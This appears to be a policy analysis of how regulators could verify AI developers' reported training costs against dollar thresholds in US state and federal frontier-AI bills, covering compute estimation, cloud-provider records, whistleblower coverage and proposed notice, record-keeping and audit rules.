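French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and share profits with staff, among other duties. Far more companies declare 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2013), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, took this gap as a sign that firms were holding back their growth. A later version of the study estimated the economic cost at 3.4% of GDP.

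*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) checked the declarations against payroll records, which are much harder to falsify. The peak at 49 disappeared when it recalculated each company's size from those records using the tax return's definition. Under-reporting was common at every size, but the share of companies doing it jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Companies with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and companies with 51 to leave out two. Under-reporting also helped companies avoid having a works council. The share with an active council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared size, not the actual size, passed 49.

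The full paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), explains why under-reporting was so easy. The labour code's headcount was complicated, employers did not have to declare it, and workers and unions could not calculate it themselves. In practice, nobody punished a false figure in the tax return. Under New York's original cost test, developers similarly calculated the cost themselves and did not have to report it. But the Act threatened fines of up to $10 million, and a few well-known developers attract more attention than thousands of medium-sized firms.

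The French case also shows that bunching by itself proves little. If several developers reported training costs between $95 million and $99 million, no one could tell from the figures alone whether they had trained smaller models or misreported their costs.

### Chips designed around export limits

The closest example in the AI industry is Nvidia's response to American export controls. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that reached both a limit on processing performance and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia therefore needed to get below only one of them. Its H800, made for China, kept the H100's 16-bit peak speed but cut the connection speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek later trained V3 on H800s.

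A year later, the government dropped the connection-speed test and set new limits based on total processing performance and chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a total processing performance of 2,368, just under one of the new limits, 2,400. In April 2025, the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

Nvidia avoided the 2022 rule openly, publishing specifications that customers could check, so the episode is not evidence that AI companies would misreport a cost. Nvidia was also protecting sales worth billions of dollars a year, whereas a developer that stays under a $100 million threshold might save $1.5 million in compliance costs. The speed of Nvidia's response is more relevant to training-cost thresholds. Nvidia had a compliant chip ready within about a month of the rule, while officials took a year to close the gap that chip used and another 18 months to restrict the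 H20.

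## How a reported cost could be checked

A training cost is harder to check than the speed of an export-compliant Nvidia chip, which any buyer could test against the legal limit. The cost can't be determined from the finished model, and the developer holds most of the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to confirm the compute figures that developers report.

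### Accuracy and completeness

A regulator has to check both that a declared figure is accurate and that the developer hasn't left out a run that should count. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues similarly distinguish between under-reporting a model's compute and failing to declare the model.

It is easier to check that a declared cost is accurate than to check that no run was left out. The declaration names a run, so an auditor knows which chips, dates and invoices to ask about and can trace each number to a document. To find an undeclared run, the auditor has to start with outside evidence, such as a list of everything the developer rented that year, and look for work missing from the declaration. Even a complete search of one cloud company's records would not rule out a run at another. If a developer has classified itself as exempt and filed nothing, the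 regulator may also have to find the developer first.

How hard a reported cost is to check also depends on what the law counts. A test based on the final training run requires evidence about only that run, whereas Michigan's bill counts 12 months of spending, so leaving out a single run can change the result. A broader count gives an auditor more to look for, although a company's accounts should already include everything in a company-wide total like the FRONTIER Act's.

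### What each record shows

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it proves | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices, contracts and ledgers | Developer and cloud company | The amount paid and the chip-hours bought | Very small for these amounts |
| Job records and run logs | Mainly the developer | How many hours each job used | Small if the logs are complete and honest |
| Cloud companies' customer records | Cloud company | The most training a customer could have done there | Can be large, because customers do other work too |
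| Chip inventories | Developer and chip sellers | The most chip-hours a company's own chips could supply | Very large for a company with many chips |
| Electricity readings | Data-centre operator and utility | Roughly how much computing took place | About a third in the example below |
| Model size and training data | Developer, which sometimes publishes them | Roughly how many operations the training took | Up to a factor of two, and more in dollars |

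Invoices are strong evidence because both the buyer and the seller keep copies, and the auditor can ask the seller to confirm them. The seller's confirmation is less reliable if the seller is a cloud company that also owns or invests in the developer. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) describes a market dominated by Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, so a regulator could often get the seller's copy from one of three companies.

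An invoice for computing may not show the final price. A developer that promises to spend $500 million over three years might get a discount on everything it buys, including storage and networking, and someone has to decide how much of that discount to apply to a particular training run. If the law values computing at market prices, the invoice is useful mainly as a record of the type of chip, the hours used and the dates.

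An invoice also can't show what the chips were doing. For that, an auditor needs the log of the training run and the records of the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. At a site with 100,000 chips, Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, which would make separate logs for every chip unwieldy. They suggest that regulators accept totals and averages, such as the average number of chips taking part and the total running time. An auditor can easily check these figures against each other. A run on 30,000 chips for 86 days uses about 62 million chip-hours, so if a developer reported the same total for 20,000 chips over the same period, at least one of the figures would be wrong.

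Dollar thresholds are simpler to check from hardware records than operation thresholds. An auditor can calculate a cost from chip-hours and a price per chip-hour, but to calculate an operation count, the auditor needs chip-hours, the chip's peak speed, the number format and the utilisation.

Cloud companies hold a second set of usage records. To bill customers and run their data centres, these companies already collect much of the information a regulator would need, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The records can indicate whether a job was large-scale training and how much compute it used. Unless the cloud company looks at the customer's code and data, they can't show what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, but a cost check rarely needs those details.

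Software can help pick out training jobs. Ansari cites work in which software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Software that accurate could still raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would find 19 of the 20 training runs but also flag 49 of the other 980 jobs, so about seven in ten of its flags would be wrong. Researchers haven't systematically tested such software on customers who try to disguise their jobs.

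Chip inventories are most useful for checking small companies. A company that owns 5,000 chips has at most 43.8 million chip-hours a year, so it can't have completed a 62-million-hour run in that time without renting more chips. But Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, enough for about 3 billion chip-hours a year. An inventory that large can't be used to determine whether any one run cost more than $100 million.

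Electricity readings are also too imprecise to settle a close case. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts, then 100 gigawatt-hours could represent 62 million to 83 million chip-hours. A meter cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly suggest a training run.

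### Estimating the cost from outside

An outsider who knows a language model's size and how much data it learned from can estimate the compute without seeing any hardware records:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Active weights are those the model uses for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per active weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Erben and colleagues compare this formula with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and the detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

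DeepSeek-V3 shows how the check works. The model has about 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek also reported using 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, enough for 9.5 × 10^24 operations at full 16-bit speed. The implied utilisation is 35%, well within the usual range of 20% to 60%. Against the chips' 8-bit speed, which DeepSeek used for much of the work, it is about 17%, a little low but still plausible.

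So the published hours fit the published size. But DeepSeek supplied both sets of numbers, and the check doesn't cover the experiments DeepSeek left out. Erben and colleagues see the same weakness in comparing several estimates from one developer, because a developer that falsified its inputs consistently could pass.

The comparison is also too coarse to catch a small understatement. Estimates based on hardware and on model size can differ by a factor of two even when both are made honestly, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. A developer that spent $130 million and reported $95 million would be well within both margins.

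Converting operations into dollars adds more error. On H100s, a run of 10^26 operations takes 47 million chip-hours at 60% utilisation and 140 million at 20%. At $1.45 per chip-hour, the run could cost between $68 million and $204 million.

Outside estimates are more useful for deciding whom to investigate. If an estimate is right to within a factor of two, a run estimated at over $200 million is above a $100 million threshold and one estimated at under $50 million is below it. The regulator could then examine invoices closely only for runs in between. However, many developers don't publish the size of their models or the amount of training data, which makes their runs harder to estimate.

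For those developers, a regulator could try to infer compute from test scores, since models trained with more compute generally do better. Erben and colleagues suggest this as a possible spot check on models declared well below a threshold. But a distilled model may score far higher than other models trained with similar compute, so a surprisingly high score would justify asking for records but wouldn't prove the declaration false.

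### Reconciling 62 million hours with 81 million

Suppose a law sets a $100 million threshold based on the developer's own cost and counts only the final training run, including reinforcement learning. A developer reports 62 million chip-hours at $1.45 each, or about $90 million. Its cloud company's bills show 81 million chip-hours at the same price, or about $117 million.

The 19 million extra hours may have innocent explanations. An auditor could expect to hear each of the explanations below, but the split of hours among them is invented.

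| Explanation | Chip-hours | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were serving customers | 4 million | Deployment records and logs of customers' requests |
| The developer ran small experiments or trained other models | 5 million | Job records showing which weights each job started from and saved |
| The developer abandoned a full-size run | 4 million | Saved weights and the final run's log, showing that the final run did not start from them |
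| Reserved chips stood idle | 4 million | The reservation contract, compared with the scheduler's records |
| Hardware faults wasted part of the run | 1 million | Fault reports, the run log and any refund from the cloud company |
| The bills include days before or after the run | 1 million | Dates on the bills and in the run log |

At $1.45 an hour, the run reaches $100 million at just under 69 million hours. The developer is therefore under the threshold if slightly more than 12 million of the extra hours belong to other work, so the auditor doesn't have to account for every hour.

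Some explanations can be true and still add to the cost. Time lost to faults is part of the run, which brings the total to 63 million hours and $91 million. If the final run started from weights saved in the abandoned run, the abandoned run's 4 million hours probably count too, for a total of $97 million. Adding the idle hours, on the grounds that the developer was holding the chips for this run, would bring it to $103 million. That last step depends only on whether idle time is treated as part of a run's cost.

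An explanation can also be suspect because it accounts for too many hours. During Llama 3's training, hardware failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures reduced utilisation by only 1%. A developer that blamed faults for 10 million of the missing hours would have to explain why its hardware was so much less reliable than Llama 3's.

Because the developer labels its own jobs, an auditor should test a sample of the labels against other evidence. A job that served customers should have produced steady external network traffic, which the cloud company can measure without reading the data. A separate experiment should have left its own saved weights.

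Each exclusion in the law adds a label that the auditor has to test. Erben and colleagues would leave abandoned branches out of a model's compute, but Casper and colleagues argue that developers could use such exclusions to omit a lot of work. Counting everything except customer service would make the audit simpler. In the example, the total would be 76 million hours, or $110 million, and the auditor would need to check only the 5 million hours attributed to customer service or to days outside the project.

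A reconciliation covers only the bills the auditor has seen. If the developer had rented another 20 million hours from a second cloud company, the first company's records could match exactly and the total would still be wrong.

### Finding undeclared runs

To find undeclared training runs, Erben and colleagues start with the companies that have enough compute to carry them out. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers and those customers' owners, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Regulators could also map large groups of chips using company announcements, compulsory reports and chip sellers' sales records. They could then question any listed company that has declared no model. Being listed doesn't show that a company broke the law, since it may be using its chips only to serve customers.

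The study suggests satellite images and energy tracking as a last resort for developers suspected of persistent false reporting. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to find unauthorised training or data centres, and groups them partly by how much access the inspected country has to allow. Such measures would be excessive for most developers near a dollar threshold, and satellite images can't show what a training run cost.

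Employees who worked on a training run may be a better source than a list of chips, because they can tell a regulator that the run exists and where to find the records. Erben and colleagues therefore include whistleblowers among the few sources that help with both accuracy and completeness.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect a large training run that a developer has split among several accounts or cloud companies. The method classifies each job by its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers. A job counts as training if all three exceed set limits, and as potential training if only one or two do. The method then adds up a customer's jobs that follow one another or exchange a lot of data, and flags the customer for inspection if the total exceeds the legal threshold.

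The method sets a lower limit for single jobs than for the combined total, so that it doesn't miss the parts of a divided run. Seferis and Fist suggest a single-job limit of 10^24 operations for a legal threshold of 10^26. A job of that size costs about $2 million on H100s at the November 2026 price, so cloud companies would have to record work by many customers that would never spend $100 million on training.

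The paper concludes that detection is probably feasible, but it depends on several assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training.
- These companies can measure the relevant features of each job and know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish its model within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the assumption about reporting is the furthest from current practice. They reasoned through different cases to support their conclusion but did not run a trial on real frontier training, and they note that the public datasets for such work don't represent training at that scale. They also identify one case where the method would fail, which is a run whose parts need almost no communication with one another.

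To check a cost against a dollar threshold, a regulator could have cloud companies report chip-hours and then calculate the total cost at the price the law requires. The hardest part would be linking customers that belong to the same company. If three subsidiaries each rented chips, their jobs would look like the work of three separate companies unless the cloud companies also recorded who controlled each customer.

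The research organisation RAND has also studied monitoring by cloud companies, using game theory, which models how people or organisations act when each has to consider what the others will do. According to Ansari's summary, RAND used the language model BLOOM as an example and found that, in theory, a divided training run could go unnoticed if the cloud company checks only the size of each job. Identifying customers doesn't depend on a compute limit in the same way, but the company then needs information about who the customer is and what it intends to do. RAND also suggests measuring how much of a job consists of multiply-and-add operations, which are typical of AI work.

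That result assumes a developer that tries to avoid detection, so it can't show how many real developers would try. It does support Seferis and Fist's choice to judge a customer's jobs together. In 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* added that training spread across different locations can be harder to detect than training in one large data centre. Its proposed countermeasures include forensic accounting, which suits a dollar threshold because a developer has to pay for the chips wherever they are.

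### Sharing records among cloud companies

A cloud company that sees only part of a developer's training can't calculate the total cost. If a developer bought $39 million of compute from each of three companies to train one model, each company would see spending well below a $100 million threshold, although the total would be $117 million. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect such a run to be hard to detect unless cloud companies share information.

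The developer's own accounts should contain all three bills, so an honest developer can show the total without the cloud companies sharing information. Their information is needed mainly when the accounts are incomplete or the developer has filed nothing.

Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies track each customer's chip-hours and get a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold. The companies wouldn't have to look at customers' data or code. But if a training run were spread over several companies, someone would still have to combine their figures.

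Checking records of compute use reduces a developer's privacy, even without access to its data, because the records can show when it has started a large project and roughly how much it is spending. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that customer identification conflicts with other rules, including privacy rules.

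In the United States, constitutional limits on searches could also apply. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, warns that courts may treat a cloud company as an agent of the government if the company has no purpose of its own for monitoring customers. It says that figures on compute use would probably get less protection than encrypted content. A cost check based on chip-hours that the company already records for billing would therefore be easier to defend than one that inspected what customers were training.

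Competition law is another obstacle, because the companies that would share records are rivals. If they exchanged customers' names, volumes and prices, they could use them to avoid competing for one another's customers. Some also develop AI models themselves, so they could learn from the data that a competitor had begun a large training run. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the cloud market already raises competition concerns, but they expect oversight to add little to them because it would affect only the largest customers and the companies able to serve them.

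Sending the records to a regulator would avoid most of this exchange. The cloud companies could report chip types, hours and dates without prices, and use a code for each customer, as Seferis and Fist suggest. All the companies would need to use the same code for the same customer, so someone would still have to know which customer each code identified.

A dollar threshold alone might not justify setting up such a system, but governments also have national security reasons to want one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* reports that both the Biden and Trump administrations have proposed customer-identification rules for cloud companies. It describes how Shenzhen University used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, which became known only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. If governments adopt such rules, a regulator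 checking training costs could use some of the same records.

### Facts and judgements in a dollar figure

Auditors could use ordinary accounting methods to closely check the type of chip, the hours billed, the dates and the amount paid, because the developer and its supplier both have records of them. They could also check how many hours each job used if the developer kept complete logs.

Other parts of the figure depend on judgement, such as whether to count idle chips, which source of market prices to use and how long a developer's own chips will last. An auditor can ask whether the developer had good reasons for its choices and made the same ones for its other models, but cannot determine from invoices which choices are right.

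Checking that a developer has declared every training run also takes judgement, but for a different reason. Whether a run was left out is a question of fact, but an auditor who finds no undeclared runs can't be certain that none exist. The auditor should be more confident if the developer's accounts, the cloud companies' reports and the chip records all agree than if all the evidence came from the developer.

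The auditor should therefore look for different things depending on how far the reported cost is from the threshold. If a developer reports $60 million, using a different source of prices or a shorter chip life probably would not alone raise the total to $100 million, so the main risk is that the developer left out a training run. If it reports $95 million, either change could be enough, so the auditor should start with how the developer chose its price and what it counted.

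## Record, disclosure and audit rules that make checks possible

These checks work only if the developer has kept the records and someone else has a right to see them. The RAISE Act as passed guaranteed neither. A developer that judged itself under the threshold did not have to file anything or keep evidence of how it reached that judgement.

### How self-classification worked in New York

Under the New York State Senate's final text, a large developer had to keep its safety protocol and the details of its safety tests for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. It did not have to record its training cost, keep the bills that supported the figure or report it to the state. The attorney general could ask to see the safety protocol, but a developer that considered itself exempt would not have had one.

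The ban on false statements left the same gap. It applied to a "large developer" and to documents that the Act's transparency section required. The ban therefore bound any developer that was really over the threshold, whatever it claimed, but the section did not require a cost calculation. If the developer recorded $95 million for a $130 million run, the false entry itself would not have broken the Act. The violation would have been the failure to publish a safety protocol, and to prove that, the state would first have had to prove the cost. The attorney general may have had general powers to demand the records, but would have needed some reason to suspect the company.

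The first print of the bill, from March 2025, came closer to closing the gap. It required a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and to send the attorney general its total compute cost along with the audit report. The auditor had to check compliance with the whole section, which included both the duty to file the cost and the ban on false statements, so the audit would have covered a deliberately false cost figure.

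In that print, the New York State Senate also required anyone who set out to train a model that would make them a large developer to publish a safety protocol and send it to the attorney general before training began. Lawmakers removed the audit, the cost filing and this pre-training duty from the version that passed. Even the first print relied on developers to recognise that they were over the threshold or about to cross it, and one that expected to spend $98 million would have filed nothing.

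### Checks on coverage and checks on conduct

A regulator can check whether a law applies to a developer (coverage) or whether a covered developer complies with it (conduct). Nearly all the audit and filing rules in these texts concern conduct.

| Text | What the developer files with the government | Yearly outside audit | Does anyone check the training cost or spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first print | Safety protocol, incidents, total compute cost | Compliance with the transparency section | Partly, for developers that accept they are covered |
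| RAISE Act, as passed | Safety protocol, incidents | None | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Owners, addresses, contacts, risk summaries, incidents | None | No, and the law has no cost test |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Nothing routine; it publishes its reports | Compliance with the safety protocol | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Owners, addresses, contacts, risk summaries, incidents, audit report | Compliance with the safety framework and reporting rules | No, and the law has no cost test |
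| California SB 53 | Risk summaries, incidents | None | No, and the law has no cost test |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Owners, addresses, contacts, risk summaries, incidents, audit report | Compliance with the developer's own framework | No, although spending decides the tier |

The omission matters most in Michigan, because both of its tests are in dollars. The auditor there would assess whether the developer had followed its safety protocol, whether the protocol was clear enough to judge, and whether the developer had made false statements or improper redactions in its published documents. The auditor would need one expert in corporate compliance and one in AI model safety, but would not need anyone able to reconcile a cloud bill with a training log. The developer would have to provide whatever was reasonably necessary for the assessment, which would not normally include invoices.

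Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as one of the law's main additions to the California and New York model. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. A law with a cost threshold could copy those safeguards, but its auditor would have to check training costs instead.

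Registration rules do more to expose a developer that hasn't filed. New York and Illinois both require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, and both can charge $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information. Over a year that is $365,000, a little more than the low estimate of a developer's first-year compliance costs. The daily penalty in the New York State Senate's amended Act applies to "any person", so the state doesn't have to rely on how a developer classifies itself. Both states will also publish a list of the companies that have filed, which lets rivals and journalists see who is missing. Registered companies have a financial reason to look for missing ones, because they share the cost of running the programme and each pays less if more register.

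None of this confirms a training cost, but a similar register could work for a law with a cost test. It would need to list developers that claim to be exempt as well as those that accept the duties, at least in a version only the regulator sees.

The U.S. House's FRONTIER Act uses AI spending to separate its tiers but does not require developers to report that spending. Its annual auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, and licensed verifiers for the upper tier would judge whether the developer had reduced its risks enough. A developer that had spent $1.2 billion but put the figure at $950 million would avoid registration and the audit, and no one else would be responsible for checking the figure. The bill would fine an unregistered large developer $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, but someone would first have to establish that the developer was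 large.

The federal gap is narrower than New York's was, because every developer above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model, regardless of spending. Officials would know that the $950 million developer existed and could ask about its accounts. The Commerce Department could add a line for spending to the disclosure form, but only companies that already considered themselves large would have to fill it in.

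California lawmakers dropped an audit requirement from their bill that would have started in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, they told the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations, so officials who discovered a gap in the definitions would have to wait for the legislature to act.

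*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. The state can often apply a revenue test using a company's accounts, but a training-cost test would require it to start verifying before it knew which companies the law covered. SB 53's disclosures come only from developers that have already accepted that the law covers them.

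### Employees who know the cost

The people most likely to know that a developer has misreported its training cost work in finance or run its computing clusters, but whistleblower rules in frontier AI laws mostly protect other staff. In California and Illinois, the special protection covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report violations of the law as well as dangers to the public. An accountant who saw a $130 million training run recorded as $95 million would not qualify for the protection. California's lawmakers also removed contractors from it, although a developer may well use contractors to manage its data centres.

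Michigan's bill protects a wider group, including contractors and corporate officers, but only if they report a critical risk to the public, and a false cost calculation is not in itself a critical risk. An employee who sued would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that they were about to make a protected report, and an employer that retaliated would face a civil fine of at most $500. The first print of New York's bill similarly limited what staff could report, and the two later versions have no whistleblower section.

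General employment law fills some of the gap. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the state's labour code already protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. Illinois and Michigan keep their general whistleblower laws in force alongside the new rules. But an employee might struggle to identify a violation under a law like the original RAISE Act, because the developer only had to assess prices reasonably and did not have to file the result. If the law required a signed cost statement, the employee could point to a false entry in it.

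### What financial filings supply

Large companies already pay auditors to examine their spending, so a legislature might hope to rely on that work. Two leading developers' accounts became public in 2026. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company submits before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported that the company had $8.945 billion of this expense in the first half of 2026, and revenue of $16.286 billion.

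Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on compute and infrastructure, and would have reached $100 million in about two days. A regulator could identify a company of this size as a big spender without inspecting its training logs. For a company-wide test like the FRONTIER Act's, audited accounts are probably the best place to start.

They are much less useful for a test that applies to a single model. Suppose two developers each report $900 million of compute expense and each spend $540 million of it on serving customers. One spends 10% of the remaining $360 million, or $36 million, on its largest model. The other spends 30%, or $108 million. Their accounts could look the same, although only the second has a model that cost more than $100 million.

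Accounts also follow financial years, but a training run can span two. They record what the company paid, not the market value that Michigan and the original RAISE Act use. Financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors. One common rule of thumb sets that level at about half a percent of revenue, or $81 million for Anthropic's half-year. An auditor using that rule could ignore a $30 million mistake about which model a group of chips had trained. Half-year figures in an S-1 are also normally unaudited.

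The large sums in press coverage are even less informative about past training costs, because they cover future spending on compute rather than finished runs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes that figure from the S-1, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Suppliers' accounts can help check a developer's reported spending. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which an investment site published before the filing became public, mentions a reported compute contract worth $1.25 billion a month that was disclosed in SpaceX's filing, not Anthropic's. OpenAI's audited statement for 2025, which reached the public through the press, shows $34 billion of costs, close to half of which went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A regulator could therefore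 confirm a large part of OpenAI's spending with one supplier.

A smaller developer's total compute spending can sometimes show that a model fell below a $100 million threshold. If audited accounts show that the developer paid only $70 million for compute over the whole period it spent training the model, the model can't have cost more than that under an own-cost rule. Under a market-price rule it still could, if the developer rented its chips at a large discount. But many developers near the threshold are private companies that don't publish accounts.

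### Notice and an itemised statement

The simplest way to keep developers from staying silent is to require them to notify the regulator at a lower figure, such as $50 million for a $100 million threshold. Each developer would identify itself, the companies it was working with and roughly how much compute it planned to use. The lower figure could count all compute for developing models, without the exclusions that might apply to the threshold, so that it is easy to calculate.

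Developers could still falsely claim to be under the lower figure, but they would have to understate their costs by more. A company with a $130 million run would have to understate its cost by 23% to get below $100 million and by 62% to get below $50 million. Outside estimates would also become more useful. An estimate accurate to within a factor of two would only have to exceed $100 million, rather than $200 million, to show that the developer should have come forward.

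A notice might take 20 hours of a lawyer's time, which would cost about $2,000 at the Californian wage used in the earlier estimates. The law should keep the notice out of public records because rivals would like to know that a company was about to start a large training run. Start-ups could fairly object that legislators chose $100 million to leave them alone. That is a good reason to keep the notice to a page and attach no safety duties to it, whereas the first print of New York's bill required a protocol before training.

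After training, a developer above the lower figure would file a cost statement signed by a senior officer. For each run, it would list the chip type, chip-hours, dates, supplier, price and the weights the run started from. It would also list each run the developer left out of the total and explain why. The hypothetical project described earlier would report five compute items totaling $150 million, count the main run and the reinforcement learning, and explain why the other three didn't count.

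Such a statement would make doubtful readings of the law visible. A developer that believed reinforcement learning was outside the final run could still argue the point, but it would have to write "reinforcement learning, $16 million, excluded" where an official could see it and disagree. The regulator could then publish guidance for everyone. A developer that lied deliberately would create a specific false document signed by a named person. The law would have to prohibit false statements by "any person" who files, because limiting the ban to large developers would repeat New York's mistake.

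If the statement took 150 hours, it would cost about $15,000 at the same wage. The confidentiality risk is greater than with a notice, because the lines would show how a company divides its compute between experiments, data and training. Illinois partly addresses this by exempting unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from its public-records law. Developers could still object that a state agency might be hacked or leak the data. The best answer is to ask for totals for each run and leave the detailed logs with the company.

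### Records, prices and cloud companies

Those logs must still exist when someone asks for them. A retention rule would require developers to keep invoices, contracts, job records and a list of the saved weights each run started from. Existing texts set a retention period for safety documents of the model's time in use plus five years. That period would also suit compute records, but none of the texts applies it to them.

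The duty to keep records has to begin well before a developer reaches the threshold. A company that trains the first $45 million stage of a model may not know that two more will follow, and by the third stage it could have deleted the first stage's records. Starting the duty at $5 million, a figure Michigan and New York both use elsewhere in their tests, would cover the early stages. The law could also presume that any billed hours the developer can't explain went into the model. In the earlier example of 62 million reported hours and 81 million billed hours, a developer that had lost its logs would have all 81 million counted.

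Storing the records would cost little if the rule required one entry per job rather than readings from every chip. The records would stay with the developer, so the regulator couldn't leak them. The main objection is that the developer's opponents in unrelated lawsuits could demand the records, including evidence about its data and research. A narrow list of required records would reduce that risk, because a chip-hour total doesn't reveal the training data.

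The official quarterly price list suggested earlier would stop developers from choosing among defensible prices. It would also save them money, because they would no longer need to survey the market or pay for a legal opinion on what counts as an average price.

The regulator would need data on actual sales to calculate a good average, which creates a confidentiality problem if only a few companies sell a chip. For example, if two companies sell a chip and the official price is $2.50, a company that knows it made 60% of the sales at $2.40 can work out that its competitor charges $2.65. In such cases, the regulator could combine similar chips or use published indexes. Developers may also object that the official price will be out of date, and sometimes it will be, since one index for B200s rose 40% in three months. But they would know the price in advance, and a slightly stale price that applies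 to everyone is easier to plan around than a more accurate one that a court might later reject.

Regulators can get access to cloud companies' records in two ways, and they need both. The first is with the developer's consent. When a developer files its cost statement, it could authorise the regulator to confirm the chip-hours with each supplier it lists, much as auditors write to a company's bank to confirm its balance. This is cheap and raises fewer privacy concerns because the developer has agreed to it, but it can't reveal a supplier that the developer left off the list.

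Each cloud company could send the regulator a yearly list of customers whose chip-hours were worth more than $25 million at the official price. That is about 970 H100s running all year. A developer that divided a $117 million project equally among cloud companies would need at least five to stay off every list.

The list is the most intrusive of these rules. It would cover companies that have never trained a model, and officials could see from it which businesses were expanding. Civil-liberties lawyers could object that the state was collecting records without suspecting anyone, and limiting the list to chip-hour totals would only partly address that objection. A legislature persuaded by it could drop the list and keep the confirmations, but would then depend on employees and rivals to report developers that filed nothing.

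### An audit of the exemption

The existing audit rules apply only to developers that accept they are covered. An audit of coverage would examine developers that say they are exempt. The audit team would need accountants who can trace a bill and allocate a discount, and engineers who can read job records and tell whether a run started from another run's weights. It would not need the AI safety expertise that Michigan, Illinois and the federal bill all call for.

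The accountants could do this through an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which they carry out a fixed set of checks and report what they find. They would not have to give an opinion on the company's finances as a whole. A regulator could specify the checks, such as confirming every supplier, testing a sample of job labels and tracing the final weights back to their first run.

An audit that took 600 hours at $350 an hour would cost $210,000. The hours and the rate are assumptions, since nobody has yet carried out an audit like this, but at that cost it would be excessive to require one from every developer that gave notice. A sensible rule would require an audit only if the developer's full compute total is above $100 million and its exemption depends on leaving something out of that total. A developer could also avoid the audit by accepting that the law covers it.

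Auditors would see much sensitive information. Illinois and the federal bill let developers restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to review the material on site. The same limits would suit a cost audit if auditors could still compare the developer's logs with the supplier's bills. A more serious problem is that the developer would choose and pay its auditor. Bans on financial ties and result-based fees help, but an auditor who wants to be rehired may still be reluctant to challenge a client. The regulator could choose the auditor from an approved list and bill the developer, although few firms may have the right mix of skills at first.

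### A minimum package for a $100 million threshold

Record, disclosure and audit rules can enforce only the law's own definition of training cost. If the law counts only the final run, an honest statement for the three-stage model will show $45 million and the developer will be exempt. The rules below therefore assume that the law adds up every stage that contributed to a model's weights, includes spending by affiliates and contractual partners, and values all compute at an official price.

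| Rule | Route it addresses | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at $50 million from any person, including affiliates and partners | Silent self-classification; dividing a project among companies | A developer that hides the whole project |
| Official quarterly price for each common chip | Choosing the lowest price; discounts; cheap compute abroad | Chips with no good equivalent on the list |
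| Signed statement of every run, its starting weights and any teacher model | Narrow counting; staged training; undisclosed distillation | A false statement that matches false records |
| Records from $5 million, with unexplained hours counted | Relabelled runs; deleted evidence | Forged logs |
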